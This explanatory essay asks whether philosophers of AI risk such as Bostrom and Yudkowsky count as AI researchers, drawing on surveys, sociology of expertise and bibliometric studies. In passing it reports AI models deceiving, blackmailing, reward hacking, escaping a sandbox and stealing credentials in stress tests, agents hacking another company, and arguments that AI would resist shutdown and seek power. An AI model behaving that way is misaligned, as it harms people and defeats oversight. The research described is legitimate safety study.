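# Whether Bostrom, Yudkowsky and other philosophers of AI risk count as AI researchers, and what follows for claims of expert consensus

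## The people, the two kinds of work and the claims about consensus

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that future AI systems will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, did as much as anyone to build the case that this risk is real, and neither became known for building or testing AI systems. People who argue about the risk in public often cite what "AI experts" or "AI researchers" believe. What those experts believe depends partly on whether people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky count as experts.

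Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, made a claim of this kind in November 2026. He told TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster, that the median AI researcher in surveys by the group AI Impacts sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it.

The 10% figure is right, but the paraphrase is a little loose. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, gives 10% as the median probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A respondent who answered 10% could therefore have been thinking of machines taking lasting control but leaving people alive.

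For its surveys, AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach who published in a given year at one of six venues. Its *FAQ* lists five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. For the latest survey the year was 2023. None of the work Bostrom or Yudkowsky is known for appeared at those venues that year, so it would not have earned either man an invitation. Subject and seniority don't affect who is invited, so a doctoral student who co-authored a single paper on image compression at one of these venues would qualify.

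So a MIRI employee was citing people from outside MIRI's tradition, which makes sense: 10% from people with no stake in MIRI's arguments is more persuasive than a higher number from MIRI itself. (The separation is not total, since MIRI has funded forecasting work at AI Impacts.)

Other pollsters define "researcher" differently. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 "researchers". According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews accepted anyone who had written or contributed to a paper on AI or machine learning, including preprints. Bostrom and Yudkowsky have both written papers about AI, so they would probably have qualified.

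A median of 10% does not by itself establish an expert consensus, which means agreement on a stated claim by a large majority of the people competent to judge it. Answers can be spread widely around a median. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more. The respondents have no consensus on how big the risk is, but the quartiles imply that about three in four put the chance at 1% or higher, which is a large majority for the claim that the risk is not negligible. Hanania therefore goes too far in concluding that the field cannot agree on anything.

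### Bostrom and Yudkowsky

Bostrom, born in Sweden in 1973, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford from its founding in 2005 until it closed in 2024. He now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded. His best-known book is *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to an intellect much better than the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom argues that such an intellect is possible, that people would find it hard to control, and that it could take over the world in pursuit of whatever goal it had.

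His recent work is harder to classify as a warning. In a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he weighs the risk of catastrophe against the deaths of people waiting for medicine that a superintelligence might discover. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that, under some assumptions, the best course in his models is to speed up development towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) and then pause before full deployment.

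Yudkowsky, born in Chicago in 1979, co-founded MIRI in 2000 under another name and is still a research fellow there. At first he expected advanced AI to be friendly. His best-known book on AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with MIRI's president Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises the reasons: machine ability has no ceiling at the human level; the goals that engineers specify in training will no longer be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself; and engineers "grow" a modern AI system more than they design it, so they cannot tell what it plans by inspecting its internals.

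Yudkowsky has called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, while in Bostrom's models the best choice is sometimes to develop AI quickly. People who do conceptual work on AI risk therefore disagree about policy, and including them in a count of experts would not add support for only one position.

### Technical and conceptual work

In machine learning, engineers set up a model with many adjustable numbers, choose a measure of error, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers on example data until the error falls, instead of writing the system's rules themselves. Technical machine-learning work is designing, training, testing or mathematically analysing systems that learn from data. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns faster when it sees easy examples first. She trains two copies, one on sorted data and one on shuffled data, and compares their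 errors on examples neither has seen. If the copy trained on sorted data does no better, her idea was wrong, at least for that model and data, and another laboratory can repeat the test.

Conceptual work on advanced AI uses arguments or abstract models, not experiments on trained systems, to reason about what future AI systems would want, do or cause. A central example is what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any final goal is less likely to reach it if someone switches the agent off, so it has a reason to avoid that. It also has a reason to acquire money, energy and computing power, because more of these would help with almost any goal. And it has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because after the change it would no longer work towards the present one. An agent capable enough to notice all this would tend to resist shutdown and gather resources,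 even though nobody asked it to.

The argument involves no experiment, so a critic has to reject one of its steps. The critic can deny that future systems will be agents with final goals in the relevant sense, or accept that they will have such goals but deny that they will act on these reasons. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, takes roughly this line when he says that superintelligent machines would have no desire for self-preservation. His reply is also conceptual work, though he is a machine-learning researcher by any standard.

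"AI alignment" refers to the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and to research on that problem. The research includes both kinds of work, and some of it does not fit neatly into either.

Mathematical theory about idealised agents is one mixed case. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), by Patrick LaVictoire, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and three colleagues, studies programs that play a game against each other. Each program must cooperate or defect, and can read the other's source code first. If a program cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, two copies of it will cooperate with each other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. The programs don't learn from data, so this is not technical machine-learning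 work in the sense above. But the result is a theorem, and a competent reader can check its proof, which nobody can do with a forecast of machine takeover. One of the co-authors, Paul Christiano, later ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mentions, so the same person can move between the two kinds of work.

Experiments that test a conceptual prediction mix the two kinds of work in a different way. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes several by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers observed models behaving deceptively in stress tests and resorting to blackmail in simulated environments. In another experiment, they trained a model in a setting where it could exploit flaws in its reward system. During later security tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure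 while trying to finish its task. Training and testing learning systems is technical work, but the behaviour these researchers look for is close to what the instrumental convergence argument predicted before such systems existed.

Results like these make the argument harder to dismiss as pure speculation, but they do not prove it. A staged test shows what a model does under conditions that researchers chose. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says that the risk from current models is low, though he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Some evidence now comes from outside staged tests. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* recounts how some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 while trying to solve a problem. But the argument that AI could cause extinction still concerns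 systems that nobody has built.

### Whom to count

Some people would leave conceptual writers out, seeing them as outsiders to AI research whose scenarios have drawn attention away from harms that people can already document. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports this complaint about effective altruism, a movement that aims to use resources for the greatest possible benefit and that has come to treat AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear weapons. Critics in the article say the movement's preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The objection extends well beyond Bostrom and Yudkowsky, because its immediate target was an AI Impacts survey of published machine-learning authors. These critics object to questions that come from the conceptual tradition, even when the right people are answering them.

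This is partly right, because people who train models often learn from results within days that they were wrong, while people who reason about superintelligence may go decades without finding out that a premise was false. But machine-learning researchers who say the risk is zero can't test that claim either, and LeCun, for example, has no experiment on superintelligence to cite.

Others would count Bostrom and Yudkowsky because they helped to found a subfield. Yudkowsky popularised the safety concerns that company teams now investigate, and it would be strange to count a researcher who tests whether models resist shutdown but exclude the people who gave reasons to expect it. However, posing a good question early does not show that someone understands current systems well enough to say how likely the bad outcome is.

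Another response is to judge the arguments rather than the credentials of the people making them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* provides the main support for this by pointing out that estimates of existential risk from AI rest on theoretical argument and personal judgement about events that have never happened, and that there is no standard method for producing them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". If so, Hinton's estimate and a philosopher's both rest on reasons that a reader can examine directly.

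Most readers cannot do that, however, which is why they ask about experts. Credentials also matter for testing claims about what AI researchers believe. AI Impacts notes that people have often said nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Only a poll of people who work in AI can test that claim, however good or bad the arguments about superintelligence are.

### AI researcher and expert on AI risk

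Much of the quarrel over labels runs two questions together. One is whether somebody is an AI researcher. The other is whether he is an expert on AI risk. Coverage from the autumn of 2026 shows how loosely writers move between them:

| Source | Label |
|---|---|
| L.A. Times | Yudkowsky is a "thought leader"; Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are "leading researchers" |
| IBTimes Australia | Yudkowsky is one of five "leading AI experts", beside Hinton and Bengio |
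| Insider.gr | Yudkowsky and Soares are "AI researchers" |
| NDTV | Bostrom is an "AI risk expert" and a philosopher |

The Greek wording comes from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a digest of a Bloomberg article, and the Indian wording from NDTV's *Artificial Intelligence Sentient, Self-Aware*, an interview with Bostrom. NDTV chose the most careful wording of the four, crediting him with knowledge of the risk without claiming that he does AI research. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, treats "researchers" and "a small group of safety campaigners" as separate groups, though a person could belong to both.

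The academic paper *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also includes Yudkowsky among the "experts" whose guesses it lists for p(doom), slang for a person's probability of AI catastrophe: 0% for LeCun, about 50% for Hinton and Christiano, and almost 100% for Yudkowsky. LeCun and Hinton are AI researchers on any definition, yet their guesses are about 50 percentage points apart, so settling who is an AI researcher would not settle which of them to believe about the risk.

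*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) provides some evidence that people can have one of the two kinds of knowledge without the other. Field surveyed 111 people with machine-learning training, work experience or publications. None was unfamiliar with machine-learning algorithms, yet 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field's abstract says that 21% had heard of it, which does not fit the 63%, but on either figure most respondents knew little or nothing about the idea. AI safety researchers knew somewhat less than the other respondents about harder machine-learning topics such as Markov random fields, a family of statistical models. This second finding is weak because they made up only 9% of the sample, ten people at most, and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge.

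Those who would exclude conceptual writers can fairly say that knowing the vocabulary of AI risk doesn't make someone an expert on it. An astronomer may be unable to name the astrological houses and still be right about astrology. Field found that the people least familiar with the safety concepts were also the least concerned, and he takes this as a reason to teach the concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature, and a survey taken at one time can't show whether the familiarity or the concern came first.

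A result from the 2023 AI Impacts survey fits poorly with Field's. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole group. Field's survey measured recognition of technical terms and agreement with statements, while AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given the subject and what probability they assigned, and its sample was about 25 times larger. Only 10.3% of its respondents called the subject a particular interest, so most of the AI researchers whose answers produced the overall median do not claim to have specialised in the risk.

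## How the boundary of AI research is drawn

AI Impacts and Cybernews use different but reasonable rules for who counts as an AI researcher. Sociologists of science have studied such choices for decades, usually in disputes with higher stakes than a poll.

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Gieryn (1983), *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*. Philosophers had long looked for a feature that distinguishes science from other activities. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, meaning that evidence could in principle refute a scientific theory. According to Gieryn, critics kept finding the proposed features in activities nobody calls science, or failing to find them in what scientists actually do. Although philosophers have not agreed on a criterion, institutions still make the distinction in practice. School administrators put chemistry on the curriculum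 and leave out alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds physicists but no psychics.

In practice, according to Gieryn, scientists draw the line by picking out certain characteristics of science (its methods, its values, the kind of people who do it) and presenting them to the public in a way that excludes a rival activity. He calls this boundary-work. He thinks they do it for authority and the funding and jobs that come with it, which they would rather not share with people they regard as pseudoscientists. They also do it to protect their autonomy from politicians. His example is a 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on scientific communication, from a time when officials wanted to restrict research that might help the Soviet Union.

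Gieryn's most detailed example is John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and spent much of the late nineteenth century seeking public support for science. Tyndall's rivals were the churches and the engineers. The churches still had great influence over education and over how people explained natural events, so against them he described science as empirical and useful. He backed a proposal, never carried out, for the nation to pray for the patients of one hospital and compare death rates before and after. The engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs, many of them without a scientific education. Against them Tyndall described science as theoretical, a search for the causes behind the facts, and as worth having for its own sake, like the *Iliad*. He emphasized whichever side of science contrasted better with the rival he was addressing. Gieryn does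 not accuse him of lying, since science is both empirical and theoretical.

Earlier in the century, anatomists and their allies in Edinburgh tried to keep phrenologists out of science. George Combe and his fellow phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Their opponents replied that the theory was too vague to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton reported measurements that contradicted one of Combe's claims about the brain, Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Edinburgh University refused to appoint him to its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him set up a phrenological section.

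The anatomists had selfish reasons to want Combe excluded, because phrenology threatened their reputations and how the university divided the study of human beings. They were also right about phrenology. A selfish motive for drawing a boundary therefore does not show that the boundary is in the wrong place.

Both sides of the argument about AI risk do boundary-work of this kind. Naomi Saphra, who studies the internals of language models at Harvard, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that academics used to view alignment researchers with the suspicion they would feel towards "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion". This is the same contrast Tyndall drew between science and the churches. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AI systems without understanding them. Tyndall said something similar about brewers, who had learned from experience what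 makes good beer, but not why, and so could not explain it when a batch went bad.

Suppose a theorist reads machine-learning papers every week but has never trained a model. Someone using Gieryn's approach would examine who wants the theorist counted as an AI researcher or excluded, what audience those people are addressing, and what they would gain. The approach does not determine whether the theorist is an AI researcher.

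### Contributory and interactional expertise

This does little to help a reader decide whom to believe. Collins and Evans (2002) tried to do better in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. By their own later account, they were arguing against the view, then dominant among sociologists of science, that giving scientists less say and ordinary citizens more would fix the role of science in policy. They accepted that science is a social activity, but thought that some people know more than others about a technical question and that sociologists could say who.

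Their main distinction is between contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, and interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. Collins is the standard example of interactional expertise. He spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, but he never built a detector. In a test reported in 2006, nine researchers in the field compared his written answers to technical questions with those of a gravitational-wave physicist. Seven could not tell which was which, and the other two took Collins for the physicist.

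A person can have either kind of expertise without a degree. Collins and Evans discuss sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive fallout from Chernobyl landed in 1986. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and moved, and government scientists gave them bad advice partly because the scientists did not ask them about it. On this view, being self-taught does not show whether Yudkowsky has either kind of expertise.

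A theorist who trains no models lacks contributory expertise in machine learning, but whether they have interactional expertise is harder to judge. In their later book, *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Collins and Evans rank knowledge from reading papers below interactional expertise, because papers leave out much of what specialists tell each other. If a paper reports that a language model resisted being shut down, for example, people who run such tests will want to know whether the instructions more or less told the model to resist. They will also have heard which similar results disappeared when somebody changed a few words. A theorist who talks with them regularly might learn to ask the same questions, which might not occur to someone who only reads the papers.

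The theorist may still be a full contributor to a different specialism, conceptual work on advanced AI. But the scheme only identifies who has mastered a specialism, and mastery doesn't show whether any of the specialism's claims are true. Combe, for example, had contributory expertise in phrenology because he could do everything that a phrenologist does.

Other scholars have objected to the scheme itself. Sheila Jasanoff replied in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003) that societies make experts through their own institutions and politics, so an analyst cannot simply go out and find them. After philosophers disputed how far each category reaches, Collins and Evans wrote a two-part re-examination, the second half of which, *Expertise revisited II*, deals with contributory expertise. The distinction is still useful for AI, mainly because applying it requires specifying what someone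 is an expert in.

### Five everyday tests

Editors, pollsters and hiring committees rarely interview people for years to measure their expertise. They use quicker tests, and each one gets somebody wrong.

| Test | What it asks | Whom it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Does the person have a degree in computer science or a related field? | Leaves out Christopher Olah, a pioneer of research into the internals of neural networks, who has no university degree |
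| Employer | Does the person work at an institution known for AI research? | Lets in Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1965 |
| Publication venue | Has the person's work appeared at a leading machine-learning conference? | Leaves out Alec Radford, if we judge him on the 2018 paper about the first GPT language model, which OpenAI posted on its own website |
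| Method | Does the person do technical machine-learning work, on systems that learn from data? | Leaves out Allen Newell, a founder of AI, whose famous early programs followed hand-written rules |
| Recognition by peers | Do established AI researchers treat the person as one of their own? | Would have left out Paul Werbos in the 1970s, when few people noticed his thesis on the method that engineers now use to train neural networks |

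Publication is becoming a worse test of who counts as an AI researcher as the field speeds up. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI-testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Adam Gleave, founder of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, added that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter. A conference author list still shows whose work reviewers accepted, but it is a less reliable guide to who is doing the important work this year.

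A stricter employer test, requiring a post at an AI company or in a computer-science department, would exclude Dreyfus. It would also exclude independent researchers such as Alex Altair, who was recently vetting applicants for his own small team.

Method, which looks like the most principled of the five criteria, picks out only machine-learning researchers. In the 1960s most leading people in AI wrote rules by hand, so this criterion would exclude half the field's founders. It can't fully determine who counts as an AI researcher, although it may be the right definition for someone asking about today's systems.

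If peer recognition determines who counts as an AI researcher, the answer depends on which peers one asks. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, requires new members to earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A university hiring committee would look for quite different things. Yudkowsky is recognized by many alignment researchers but much less so by machine-learning professors, and no one has the authority to decide which group's opinion counts.

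Most working researchers pass nearly all of these tests, so the choice of test matters mainly for people like Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who pass some and fail others.

### Hubert Dreyfus and *Alchemy and AI*

Dreyfus is the best-known philosopher to have told AI researchers that they were wrong about their own subject. Brey (2001) recounts that the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in California, hired him as a consultant to evaluate its new AI programme, which Newell and Herbert Simon led. Dreyfus got the job through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at RAND.

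Paul Armer, who hired Dreyfus, thought he was getting an impartial critic. According to the Wikipedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer had not seen Dreyfus's earlier writing on AI and was surprised to receive a paper that tried to demolish the field. He held it back for a while, then decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it. RAND released the paper, and it sold very well.

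*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) begins with an inference that Dreyfus thought AI researchers had made too quickly. Computers had done some simple things that look intelligent. If harder kinds of thinking differ from simple ones only in complexity, a large enough program should be able to do them too. Dreyfus denied that complexity is the only difference. He thought alchemists had likewise mistaken early successes for progress towards a goal that their methods could never reach.

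Dreyfus drew his evidence from what people do when they think. A good chess player senses that something is happening in one corner of the board without checking every piece. Someone solving a problem sees which features are essential and which are accidental. A listener takes an ambiguous sentence in the sense that fits the situation, usually without noticing that it had another. Dreyfus held that programs working step by step through explicit rules could do none of this. He then sorted intelligent activity into four types and argued that only two of them could be done without these human abilities. Real progress on the other two, he said, would require a completely different sort of computer, and the only existing model for it was the human brain.

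Newell and Simon attacked the paper vigorously. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT's AI laboratory, wrote a book-length draft in reply. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, gave it the subtitle "A Budget of Fallacies" and made fun of a claim from a later article by Dreyfus, that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Much of the draft goes through Dreyfus's "uniquely human" forms of thinking and his use of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. But the quarrel was also about honesty. Papert called one chapter "Liars?" and used it to examine whether Simon had concealed unexpected difficulties, or had implied that a prediction of his had almost come true. (In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.)

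AI researchers also avoided Dreyfus socially. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, recalled that he was the only member of the AI community willing to be seen having lunch with him. In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, which delighted people he had criticised.

AI researchers later judged Dreyfus more kindly. Daniel Crevier, who worked in AI before writing a history of it in 1993, concluded that some of Dreyfus's comments had proved correct, and that people might have listened sooner if his tone had been less aggressive. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the field's standard textbook, accept that many of the problems Dreyfus stressed, such as background common sense, uncertainty and learning, are important. They add that AI researchers have since built ways of handling these problems into their systems, and they see this as a sign of the field's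 progress rather than of the impossibility of its goal.

Dreyfus was right that nobody would get general intelligence by writing down rules, and he said so when the leaders of the field believed the opposite. The systems that eventually handled ordinary language learned from data instead. He was wrong about the hardware, because those systems run on digital chips. He was also wrong about ping-pong and chess. Robots now play ping-pong, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, with nothing like a human sense of where to look.

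So an outsider can be right about a field when most insiders are wrong. Dreyfus's training was also relevant to the point he got right. He specialised in phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people experience and act in the world, so he knew things about skilled action that the programmers did not.

None of this shows that outsiders are usually right. The phrenologist Combe also pointed out that experts had rejected Galileo, Harvey and Newton in their own time. People remember Dreyfus because part of his criticism held up. Nobody has kept a list of the outsiders from the 1960s whose objections went nowhere, so we can't say how often an outsider's objection turns out to be correct. Insiders are sometimes wrong too. Simon's chess prediction, for example, came true thirty years late.

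Dreyfus's success gives Bostrom and Yudkowsky little support in any case. He predicted that AI researchers would achieve far less than they expected, while the argument for existential risk depends on their achieving a great deal.

### Where conceptual work sits in published research

Several recent studies have tried to measure the boundary by counting papers, which requires deciding what belongs to AI safety, and there is no agreement on that. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest answer, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They like this answer but say it fits badly with how many people in the field talk, who often use the term for work on catastrophic risks from future systems.

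In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) also argue for a broad definition and support it with a literature review. They searched two academic databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", which gave 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following references from 11 influential works. After reading and filtering, they kept 383.

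Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. The most common was noise and outliers, where a system fails because its data are messy or unusual. The rarest of the eight types was "undesirable behaviour", which included papers about superintelligent AI escaping human control. When they sorted the papers by method, purely philosophical research was also the smallest category. They conclude that AI safety continues the older safety engineering that keeps aircraft and medicines safe, and that it is a mistake to identify the field with existential risk.

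Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's results depend partly on their search terms. "Robust" is a common technical term in statistics and machine learning, so a search for it will return a lot of research on noisy data by people who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the two websites where much conceptual work appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this. Their review is good evidence that most peer-reviewed work under a broad definition of safety has little to do with extinction, but it isn't evidence of how large or how good the conceptual literature is.

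Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They say a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the two men's worries into technical problems, such as how to supervise a system whose work is too much for people to check. Unlike the engineering history, this history supports counting Bostrom and Yudkowsky as founders of the field.

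Roytburg and Miller measured who works with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, picked out candidates with lists of AI safety and AI ethics keywords, and had a language model check the results. ("AI ethics" here means research on present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.) That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

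In this network, 83.1% of the links join people on the same side of the divide between safety and ethics. Chains of five or fewer co-author links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5% expected by chance, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the labels at random.

The 83.1% shows that people mostly write with others who lean the same way, which is a milder finding than two separate communities. By Roytburg and Miller's own count, 51% of the authors in the network have a mixed record, with some keywords from each side. Two authors with strictly one-sided records on opposite sides could never have shared a paper, because that paper would have had to be pure safety and pure ethics at once. At least some mixed authors must therefore have been assigned to the side they lean towards. Roytburg and Miller also stress that 58.0% of the shortest paths between the sides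 run through 1% of the authors. With shuffled labels the figure is still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the network's structure rather than from what its authors work on.

Their map covers safety and ethics but doesn't show how far either group is from the rest of machine learning. *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026) comes closer to answering that question. Silva and co-author Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and 97.1% of them appeared at mainstream machine-learning and language-processing conferences. AI safety is now an ordinary part of machine learning, judging by where its papers appear.

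Conceptual work grew little over the same period. Silva's "agent foundations" category, which covers mathematical theory about idealised agents, had six papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total rose from 34 to 1,282. Theorists were always few at these conferences, and a much larger number of experimenters joined them. By 2025 a typical safety paper there was about attacking or constraining a language model, and almost 94% of the safety papers over the whole period relied on automated measurements.

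Silva, writing as a critic, argues that AI safety treats some people's suffering as catastrophe and racism as mere "bias". Only eight of 2,182 safety papers mention race at all. Silva acknowledges that this result follows partly from the paper's definition of safety, which puts most work on social bias in the ethics category. But Silva also checked how abstracts describe racial harm, regardless of category, and only three of 254 papers focused on race described it in safety terms. People who want to widen the boundary of AI safety therefore want to include different kinds of work, and most of them are not trying to bring in theorists of superintelligence.

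In an appendix, Silva compared the two classifications on papers that appear in both studies. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva's method put only 27.3% under safety and most of the others under reliability research or general machine learning. The disagreement came from their different definitions of safety. Anyone who reports what "AI safety researchers" believe has made an equally consequential choice of definition, often without mentioning it.

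### The charge that AI safety is a closed community

Much of a field's daily work doesn't appear in conference papers. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community through four of its activities, namely web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge.

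Ahmed and colleagues say that community-building and research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer-science student, for whom each stage of involvement supports the next. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, gets a job building language models, and in the evenings reads safety papers on the same forums. She eventually notices that one community has shaped most of her education, her career and her sense of what matters, and that politicians now listen to it too.

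The funding also comes from a small group. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a funder with roots in effective altruism, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. The article, which criticises this concentration, discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Training programmes for new researchers depend on a few donors with similar views. Many researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area are friends, housemates or partners of people at the companies whose models they study.

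Outsiders see problems with this. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore the existing literature and rediscover old methods. Another group has compared studies of "scheming" in AI models with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language were too ready to see it. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the scheming papers, and that these authors already believed superintelligence might be near.

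Sympathisers reply that every young subfield looks like this, and the reply has a lot of merit. Lazar and Nelson criticise the field's narrowness in *AI safety on whose terms?*, but they too call it a "young research program". Mainstream academics ignored alignment for years, so those who cared about it had to find their own money and talk to each other. Machine-learning researchers in general now post papers online before review. Deep learning, the approach behind all current frontier models, began in much the same way. In the 2000s it was an unfashionable interest of a few groups around Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. A Canadian research institute supported a network of them when few other funders would, and in 2013 LeCun and Bengio helped found their own conference, ICLR, now one of the six venues on AI Impacts' list.

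AI safety is also not closed to newcomers. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, have grown about twentyfold in three years. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community in depth and not to cover parallel ones, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields were at the same age.

The comparison with deep learning is weaker, however, for theorists who reason about superintelligence, because they have no public contest in which to test their ideas. In 2012 Hinton's group entered a public image-recognition contest and got about 15% of the test images wrong, compared with about 26% for the next best team. Many people who had thought neural networks were a dead end saw the result and changed their minds. Anyone with access to the models can check the work of alignment researchers who run experiments in a similar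 way.

This matters for counting experts because agreement within a closed community is weaker evidence than the number of people suggests. If a hundred people learned an argument from the same book and discuss it on the same forum, they have not judged it independently. But machine-learning researchers also share influences, including employers who profit from AI. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company's bar for publishing claims about how good AI will be was "much, much lower" than its bar for discussing the downsides. A pollster who excludes the forum writers but keeps the company researchers therefore removes only one source of shared bias.

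## Which kinds of knowledge the argument for existential risk requires

The argument that AI could destroy humanity's prospects draws on several subjects, so a person may be well placed to judge only some parts of it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. Some versions are less explicit. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares neither lay out their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could refute.

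Joseph Carlsmith is hard to classify. According to Forethought's short profile, *Joe Carlsmith*, he has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford and now works at Anthropic on Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave. He counts as an AI researcher if the test is who employs him, but his six-premise argument does not count as AI research if the test is method.

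### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans, carry them out, and understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power. Carlsmith gives probabilities for what will happen by 2070. For each premise after the first, he assumes that all the earlier ones are true.

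| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Knowledge that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Machine learning, economics |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Economics, machine learning |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Machine learning, decision theory, security |
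| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Politics, economics, security |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Security, politics |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Ethics |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10% but did not change the six figures.

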